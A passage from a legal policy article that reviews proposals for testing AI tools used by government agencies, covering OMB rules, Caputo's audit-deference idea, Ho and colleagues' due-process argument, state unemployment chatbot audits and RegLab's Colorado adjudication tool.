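The article describes four ways to bring about benchmarking. Congress could require it or tell courts to defer more to agencies that do it. Courts could hold that using an untested tool is arbitrary and capricious, though only in the few cases that reach them. The President could order agencies to do it. Finally, agencies could adopt it voluntarily, much as they audit random samples of their cases for quality. Engstrom and Ho had little confidence in this last option because an agency has more reason to publicize a tool's successes than to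 look for its failures.

In December 2020, ACUS, whose chair had commissioned that year's survey, adopted its own advice to agencies as Statement 20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It covers topics such as bias, technical capacity, procurement and oversight. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021), ACUS asks agencies to consider the risks of AI but leaves each one to decide how to weigh them against benefits such as efficiency. The statement is advisory and does not require any agency to compare its tools with a random sample of human decisions.

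The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can do more, because agencies must follow its instructions. Its current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum that replaced an earlier one. They set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important government services. A later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals with contracts for language models.

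Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must compare the tool's expected benefits with existing processes, but the comparison can be qualitative. Someone in the agency who did not work on the tool must review the assessment. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, with periodic human review where feasible.

None of this requires an agency to have people decide a random set of cases without the tool, although an agency could choose to do so in its testing. The safeguards do not apply to limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in some circumstances. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue simply because an agency had ignored it.

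The same memorandum requires large agencies to have AI governance boards. Their members are agency officials, who may consult outside experts, so the boards are narrower than those Engstrom and Ho described. The government has adopted forms of the board and the advance assessment, but not the random comparison that would inform both by showing how a tool performs against unaided staff.

Many tools may escape even these rules, depending on how agencies interpret "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes August 2026 guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. OPM concluded that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy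 group, objected that such a tool could still greatly affect who is hired. Other agencies have reasoned similarly. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo notes that agencies classed only 445 of their reported uses, about one in eight, as high-impact.

OPM's reading assumes that officials review the output independently, which benchmarking could test. Automation bias might lead staff to accept nearly everything a tool recommends, yet their agency could still consider the tool exempt because a person signs each decision.

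### Caputo's proposal to reward audits

Caputo would use the courts to give agencies a stronger reason to test their tools. Under a standard Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had properly tested, documented and monitored its AI and obtained independent verification. Agencies that had not done so would face closer review.

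The agency would keep its evidence in a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would record the tool's purpose, training data, known weaknesses, error rates for different groups, and each change made to the tool. It would be part of the administrative record, which would reduce the secrecy that Engstrom and Ho described. A challenger could use the dossier to look for a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, and could win despite the audit. If an update significantly changed case outcomes, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects.

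Caputo proposes that agencies' own audit units do the first review, and that inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, provide external reviews. A central office would examine the tools with the greatest effect on the public. These bodies would need more technical staff.

Engstrom and Ho had also suggested that Congress could offer deference in return for evidence, but the evidence they ask for differs from what Caputo asks for. The dossier must report how well a tool performs, but its listed contents do not include a random set of cases decided without the tool. An agency could therefore pass an audit with a low error rate even if its staff would have made fewer errors on their own.

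To detect automation bias, Caputo proposes that auditors check a random sample of officials' responses to AI recommendations for people who never reject one or who approve cases faster than they could read them. This would catch careless approval, but it would not show what a conscientious official would have decided without seeing the recommendation. A hold-out set can show this for a group of cases. It is less useful for finding the cause of a problem, where the dossier's record of training data and changes would help.

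## The 2024 and 2025 argument that due process requires evaluation

Engstrom and Ho had proposed testing as good policy. By 2025, Ho and three other co-authors were arguing that the law already requires agencies to evaluate their tools. This later work also focuses on the state offices that decide claims for unemployment insurance and food assistance, rather than on federal agencies. It began with a 2024 essay against the main alternative to testing, which is to apply the same safeguards to every use of AI.

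### One set of safeguards for every tool

In 2023 OMB proposed a list of safeguards for any AI that could "meaningfully influence" a decision about benefits. Agencies would have to assess the tool's impact, notify and consult the public, provide human consideration for high-risk decisions and, where practicable, let people opt out. Martin, Surani, Ho and two coauthors argued in their essay *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024) that the list suited a system that decides claims by itself, but not most of what agencies do with AI.

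Their example is unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. An adjudicator decides whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and why the job ended. Software might turn a scanned form into text, find documents, check a draft decision for errors, flag possible fraud or decide the whole claim. Each of these uses could affect the outcome, so a broad reading of the proposal would have covered them all. If checking a form for blank answers counted as AI review and many claimants opted out, the agency would have to run a second, manual system, and everyone might wait longer.

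Martin and colleagues take from *Mathews* the principle that procedure should depend on risk. They would increase scrutiny as a tool becomes more autonomous, and have staff regularly check a random sample of its output. They think public consultation makes sense for automatic decisions but not for document search. OMB's final memorandum of March 2024 softened the safeguards but still sorted tools by whether they affect rights.

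However, a tool's autonomy is an imperfect guide to its risk. If a search tool misses a doctor's letter, the adjudicator may deny a valid claim, even though the tool itself makes no decisions. The essay proposes evaluating the staff and the tool together, which became the main subject of the 2025 article.

### What states may automate

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) trace much of the states' difficulty to merit staffing, the requirement that civil servants hired and protected under merit rules make certain benefits decisions. Congress imposed this requirement on unemployment insurance in 1939, after complaints that political appointees were delaying payments.

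Federal guidance on what this means for software is contradictory. A Labor Department letter from January 2021 reserves four tasks for merit staff: advising claimants on their own eligibility, analyzing the facts to decide a claim, making the decision, and directly supervising anyone who does these tasks. It also forbids automated findings of fraud. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts automated decisions on some issues if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Under the handbook, a state could automate some decisions entirely, but under the letter it could not let a chatbot discuss a person's eligibility.

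The Labor Department also expects states to make 87% of first payments within two or three weeks. Early in the pandemic, claims rose to between 11 and 33 times their recent level, and the share paid within three weeks fell from about 90% to nearly 50%. Minnesota estimated that it needed about 4,000 staff but had roughly 1,500. Many states turned to automation without knowing whether it was legal.

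The argument starts with examples from fraud detection. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS accused about 40,000 people of fraud, mostly without human review, and a later analysis found that 93% of its findings were wrong. During the pandemic, California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged, and about 600,000 of them proved legitimate.

Chatbots spread in 2020, when some callers waited hours to reach an unemployment office. More recently, states have used AI to help decide claims. Wisconsin and Google used past decisions to train a model that would release claims on hold or leave them for staff. The head of the state's unemployment division said it "made no mistakes", but state auditors reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%. Nevada planned a tool that would use appeal hearing transcripts to recommend decisions, reportedly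 cutting the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials said a person would review every case, but a reviewer would have little time in those five minutes to find reasons to disagree.

### Two audits of state chatbots

Ho and colleagues found chatbots in 25 states and asked each one three questions about unemployment insurance. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question directly or linked to a page that did. Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, while most of the others matched questions to prepared answers. Separating the two groups in the article's appendix shows how much they differed:

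| Question | Generative (5) | Others (20) | All (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I file? | 5 helpful | 9 helpful | 14 helpful |
| What documents do I need? | 5 helpful | 3 helpful | 8 helpful |
| Am I eligible if I quit because of health issues? | 5 helpful | 1 helpful | 6 helpful |

New York's chatbot had won an innovation award but answered none of the three questions. New Jersey's responded to the question about documents with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which might persuade someone not to apply. The scoring was harsh in at least one case, because Texas's chatbot passed the user straight to a human agent, which may have been the most useful response.

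The second audit put eleven harder questions to the five generative chatbots, including calculations and a question with a false premise, though the appendix lists only ten. Indiana's and Mississippi's chatbots each answered ten correctly, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. Of the 16 failures, nine were non-answers and seven were answers that were wrong or that the researchers could not verify.

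None of the five chatbots accepted the false premise that anyone who quits because of an unpleasant boss can claim benefits. They had more trouble with numbers and dates. Florida requires claimants to have earned at least 1.5 times as much in total as in their best quarter. Its chatbot stated the rule correctly, then told a person who had earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in the best quarter that this was not enough, although the threshold was $4,500. South Dakota's chatbot said that the past earnings relevant to a claim could include earnings from months after the period of unemployment.

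A claimant who relies on such an answer usually has no remedy. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to hold the government to an official's mistaken advice that a woman was ineligible for benefits. American courts would probably treat a chatbot's advice the same way.

The audits show that confident errors occur, but they are too small to show how often. The appendix gives one result per question, though a generative model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers also did not ask call-center staff the same questions, although they want agencies to make that comparison. Staff might have done worse, and in a 2021 study that the article cites, fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a live person.

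### How the IRS tested its telephone advice

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has measured the quality of its advice for decades, and Ho and colleagues cite this as proof that evaluation is feasible. The agency introduced telephone help in 1974, and in 1978 a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out how many calls the IRS answered, how quickly, and whether the advice was right. A small first test found 87% of answers correct. GAO improved its questions and sampling over the next decade, and in 1987 it found 38% of answers wrong or incomplete.

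The IRS disputed GAO's methods and in 1988 built its own system of test calls, which GAO found reliable the next year. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls, and for 2023 it reported that about nine in ten answers on tax law were accurate.

In 1989 the IRS also tested an "expert system" that prompted staff with questions to ask callers, and early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. GAO objected that the agency had not checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all. OMB then refused further funding until the IRS had done more testing. Almost thirty years later, the SSA's studies of Insight had a related weakness because use of the software was voluntary.

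This history makes it hard to argue that a large agency can't carry out evaluations. But an expert can usually look up the answer to a tax question, whereas experts may disagree about whether someone had good cause to quit a job. Congress and GAO were also watching the IRS closely, and most state unemployment offices don't have that kind of oversight.

### Three legal arguments

Ho and colleagues argue on three grounds that adopting AI without evaluating it is probably unlawful. They concede that none of these is an explicit, binding requirement to evaluate AI, especially by comparing it with human staff.

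Their due process argument starts from settled law. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), courts have treated many public benefits as property that the government cannot take away without fair procedure, and under *Mathews* they must weigh the risk of error. An agency that has never measured its tool's error rate does not know that risk. Ho and colleagues conclude that no one can then apply the *Mathews* test properly, and that the agency is probably violating the Constitution by exposing claimants to an unknown chance of wrongful denial.

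The *Mathews* test looks more useful here than it did in 2020, when Engstrom and Ho considered an applicant who only wanted benefits sooner. The claimant in this argument may lose benefits altogether, and a single evaluation can protect everyone whose case the tool affects.

The final step goes beyond existing law. Courts have always applied *Mathews* with incomplete evidence, and in *Mathews* itself the Supreme Court considered statistics on reversed decisions without treating them as decisive. Later cases give only partial support. In the federal suit over MiDAS, an appeals court held in 2023 that the supervisors were immune because they had not violated clearly established law. Ho and colleagues read a related state case as holding that untested automated decisions violated Michigan's constitution, but in the 2022 ruling they cite, the Michigan Supreme Court decided only that claimants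 could seek damages for losing property without proper notice and a hearing. In Missouri, a federal judge ordered the food-assistance agency to report its call waiting times and its denials for missed interviews. That order shows that a court can require measurement as a remedy, but not that failing to measure is itself a violation.

The argument from the APA and similar state laws also starts from settled law. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of a problem. A tool's accuracy and its effect on different groups are surely important aspects of a decision to use it. Ho and colleagues infer that an agency must gather evidence on both.

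Courts often fault agencies for ignoring existing studies but seldom order them to produce new ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this reluctance and note that the Supreme Court has barred judges from adding to the APA's rulemaking procedures. They do not discuss *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), in which the Court said that the APA imposes no general duty on agencies to conduct their own empirical studies. A challenger would have to argue that using an untested tool on individual claims is different from issuing a rule based on imperfect data. The argument is reasonable, but no court discussed in the article has accepted it.

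The procurement argument has the clearest support in written rules. Federal purchasing rules require plans for a major system to describe how the agency will test it, and OMB requires agencies to test AI products before choosing one. But these rules do not bind states, whose own codes are often vaguer. Testing whether a product meets its contract also does not show whether claimants do better with it than with unaided staff. California requires an evaluation after large technology contracts, but the form consists of yes-or-no boxes.

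### What agencies would have to do

The amount of evaluation would depend on the stakes. Text recognition might need only an accuracy test and occasional checks, while a system that decides claims might need a randomized trial, tests for bias and continuing review. For a chatbot, Ho and colleagues describe a cycle:

1. Measure the existing service, including the number and subject of calls, their length, callers' satisfaction and the accuracy of a sample of answers.
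2. Choose a tool that addresses the worst problem. If most callers want to know the status of a claim, a simple online page may work better than a chatbot.
3. Try the tool with a small, representative group of users while continuing to measure the call center.
4. Compare the two, allowing for changes in demand and for differences in the questions people ask.
5. Keep checking after adoption, because laws, models and users change.

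The comparison can mislead. Suppose 15,000 people have questions each month but only 10,000 call. If a chatbot reaches the other 5,000, the number of calls may not fall, and an agency interested only in reducing calls would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had failed.

Ho and colleagues also admit that judging only AI would favor the existing system, however bad. In 2023, 45% of food-assistance denials were incorrect or procedurally improper, and the states responsible faced no penalty. Ho and colleagues would therefore exempt small pilots that have safeguards, and let agencies that lack data on human performance collect it while the tool is running. This keeps agencies from stalling, but an agency that starts measuring after adoption may never learn how well its staff worked before.

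Someone would also have to enforce the requirement. Claimants could ask courts to order agencies to report their own performance, but would face the barriers to suing that Engstrom and Ho described. Federal agencies could issue a binding rule, or Congress could pass a law and pay for independent regional evaluation centers. Ho and colleagues think procurement may be the most promising route. An agency could give several vendors small trial contracts, test their products against its own staff, and reserve part of the budget for the evaluation.

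Evaluation would also change merit staffing. The handbook refers to facts that lead to only one conclusion, and Ho and colleagues suggest reading this phrase to cover any decision where testing shows that AI assistance improves accuracy. On this reading, the facts favor using a tool if staff make errors in 15% of cases with it and 25% without it. The reading is strained, because the handbook means the facts of a claimant's case, not statistics about the system. An openly revised rule would better support their underlying proposal that merit staff should help design and audit tools as well as decide difficult cases and appeals.

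### Dignity, rights and lenient evaluators

Frank Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, starts from a different view of what due process is for. Pasquale thinks that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, a person should be able to explain their case, have a human decide it, receive an explanation of the decision, and appeal it. These rights would hold even if a machine were more accurate. Pasquale draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy the person judging should be someone who could also be judged. A machine does not meet this condition because it cannot lose its income or go to prison.

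Ho and colleagues agree that accuracy is not enough, and propose surveys and focus groups to find out whether claimants find a program clear, accessible and empathetic. This answers only part of Pasquale's objection. He would object to a machine taking away someone's benefits even if a survey showed that the person felt respected and was satisfied with the process. The two positions are closer in practice, because Ho and colleagues would leave complex cases and appeals to people. They differ most over automatic denials, so a tool like Wisconsin's, which could release a claim but not deny one, avoids much of the conflict.

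A related worry concerns individual rights. Even a tool that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one claimant in twenty, and that person needs notice, an explanation and someone with the power to correct the mistake. In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House called for notice and explanation, and for a right to opt out where appropriate. Martin and colleagues reply that an absolute right to opt out could slow decisions for everyone. That is a good reason to limit opting out, but a much weaker reason to limit notice or appeals. Ho and colleagues doubt that appeals do much for accuracy across a whole system, but a person who receives a wrong decision still needs a way to appeal it.

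Agencies may also judge their own tools too favorably. When Wisconsin's auditors recommended ongoing accuracy checks of the unemployment agency's model, the agency resisted, replying that it had tested the model during design. Ho and colleagues suggest independent evaluators and the regional centers as safeguards. The IRS's history supports this suggestion, since GAO, not the IRS, exposed the weakness in the expert-system trial.

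### The Colorado tool

RegLab has since put the argument into practice with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a paper from the same collaboration, explains that claimants often don't know which facts matter, employers may give conclusions without details, and adjudicators must judge whether they have enough information to decide. The collaboration's tool uses the facts of a claim to suggest topics and questions for the adjudicator, who still makes the decision.

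According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the team ran a randomized trial with real adjudicators working on historical cases and published the findings. No one's benefits depended on the test, but historical cases cannot fully reproduce a live caseload, in which a claimant may answer a new question slowly or not at all. The announcement praises the trial's rigor but does not report whether the adjudicators became more accurate or faster, so the award is not evidence that the tool works.

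RegLab and the state agency evaluated a tool they had built themselves. Random assignment limits how much their hopes could affect the comparison, but they still chose what to measure and how to interpret the results. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helps fund RegLab's work, has called the pilot "a model for other states" (RegLab, 2026). A trial by an outside group would be more convincing, and Ho and colleagues recommend independent evaluators.

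RegLab now evaluates AI tools independently and also tests tools it helps build. In September 2026 it announced that it would be the independent evaluator of AskCA, California's new AI assistant for state and local services. In October it announced a project with Colorado and Maryland to develop, pilot and test a tool for enrolling people in unemployment insurance, where it will again be both builder and tester. In November, with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, it released a blueprint for how agencies can evaluate AI in high-stakes public services. Like the 2020 proposal, the blueprint is not binding on agencies.
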